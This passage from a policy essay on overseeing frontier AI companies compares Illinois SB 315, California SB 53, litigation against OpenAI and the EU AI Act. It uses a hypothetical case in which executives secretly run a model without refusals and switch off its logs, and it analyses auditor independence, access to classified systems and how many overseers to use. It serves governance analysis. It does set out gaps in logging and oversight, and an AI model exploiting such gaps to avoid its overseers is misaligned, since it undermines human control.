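Two of the bill's general clauses could still help with the minister's request. A developer must publish a report, including any general restrictions on use, when it makes a substantially modified model available to a third party. A copy without refusals arguably qualifies, though the company could redact parts of the report for national security. The bill also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own plan. If the invented company states in its plan that it logs every version, the chief executive can't secretly switch off the logs and keep making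 that claim.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small for a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, which takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes.

California's SB 53 already requires regular reports on internal use. Transformer found that these reports go privately to a state office, where a single science adviser reviews them, and that the law sets no minimum standard for their contents. An earlier draft would have made the reports public, but companies opposed it.

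When California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, it relied on older and broader laws. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits, a far heavier sanction than the one in Illinois. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. Such a lawsuit also depends on somebody noticing the harm, as Hugging Face did when its servers were attacked. A ministry might never notice a slant in its briefings.

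The European Union has the strongest formal powers. As adopted in 2024, its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the Illinois maximum. But the duties apply mainly to models on the European market, so they may not cover a version that never leaves the company. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

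| Institution | Internal use | Secret changes | Government customers | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Yes, within an agreed scope | They look for models that defy the company | No published assignment covers them | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Yes | Only if controls or models don't work as intended | Its four commitments don't mention them | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Unauthorised ones, mainly through the company's plan | Excludes lawful federal activity | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
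| EU AI Act | Doubtful for models that stay inside the company | The Commission can investigate | Covers ordinary ministries' suppliers, but not purely military or security systems | Up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal of the model |

None of them would reliably catch the minister and the chief executive. The Commission could impose the heaviest penalty on the company, but it would first need a reason to investigate, which would most likely come from an employee.

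### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The Illinois bill forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the company from tying the fee to the result. These rules are sensible, but the company still picks the auditor and can pick a more lenient one next year.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish as recently as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wants to remove confidential information but does not seek approval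 over the full text.

The hypothetical company could pay into a fund from which the legislature's committee hires the auditor for a fixed term of, say, five years. The auditor would then have no motive to please the company, because the company would no longer influence the choice of auditor. The main difficulty is finding enough auditors. Few people outside the AI companies understand these models well, and many of those who do have worked for the companies or hope to.

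### Classified work and dangerous access

Every check becomes harder once a government runs the model on its own classified network. As the California court noted, Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude in such systems. This also means the company can't see whether officials are breaking the usage rules, so only people inside the government can check.

Forethought would treat usage records like a confidential model spec and show them to several trusted groups, including a significant number of the project's own employees. The invented company could insist that usage records from the ministries' isolated site go to a cleared inspector who works for the legislature. This requirement would be safer in a law than in a contract, since a government can refuse a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere.

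The access evaluators need is dangerous. They have to use a secret version of a model to judge what it can do, and if it doesn't refuse requests, they could ask it to plan a cyberattack or sell what they learn to a rival company. AI companies worry about such leaks and, according to Reuters, have discussed having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from serving two companies at once. Watching makes sense while an evaluator handles the model's weights, but it would ruin a confidential interview with an engineer.

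Overseers should be able to see whatever the executives see, including the most capable internal model. Otherwise the people under inspection will have better tools than the inspectors. Overseers don't need to be able to change anything or remove copies. The company should log their sessions like anyone else's, and a different overseer should read those logs. For example, the legislature's committee and the auditor could read each other's logs. The two might still collude, but they would have to trust each other with a serious secret.

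### One overseer or several rivals

A single overseer is easy to capture, because a minister has to pressure only one regulator. This is harder when the legislature, an auditor and a foreign customer's inspector all read the same system log. Rival bodies also have a motive to expose what the others missed.

Suppose each overseer has a 50% chance of noticing a secret version. If three work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 87.5%. But if each puts in less effort because it assumes the others are looking, and its own chance falls to 20%, the combined chance is only 49%, slightly worse than that of one diligent overseer. Adding overseers also helps very little if they all rely on a log that the company can falsify.

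Adding overseers increases the risk of a leak. If each has a 2% chance a year of leaking something serious, the chance that at least one does is 6% with three overseers and 18% with ten. A leak of the model's defences could help the next attacker, and it will give the company a defensible reason to exclude all overseers. A larger group will also take longer to agree on decisions.

Three or four overseers are probably enough, as long as they answer to different people and each has its own task. At the invented company, the auditor could be responsible for the inventory, the regulator for the logs and the legislature's committee for complaints from staff, and each could look at the others' work. Any of them could block an exception to the usage rules. If one doesn't reply within a week, the company should treat the silence as a refusal, so that nobody can obtain an unlogged model by waiting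 until an overseer is away.
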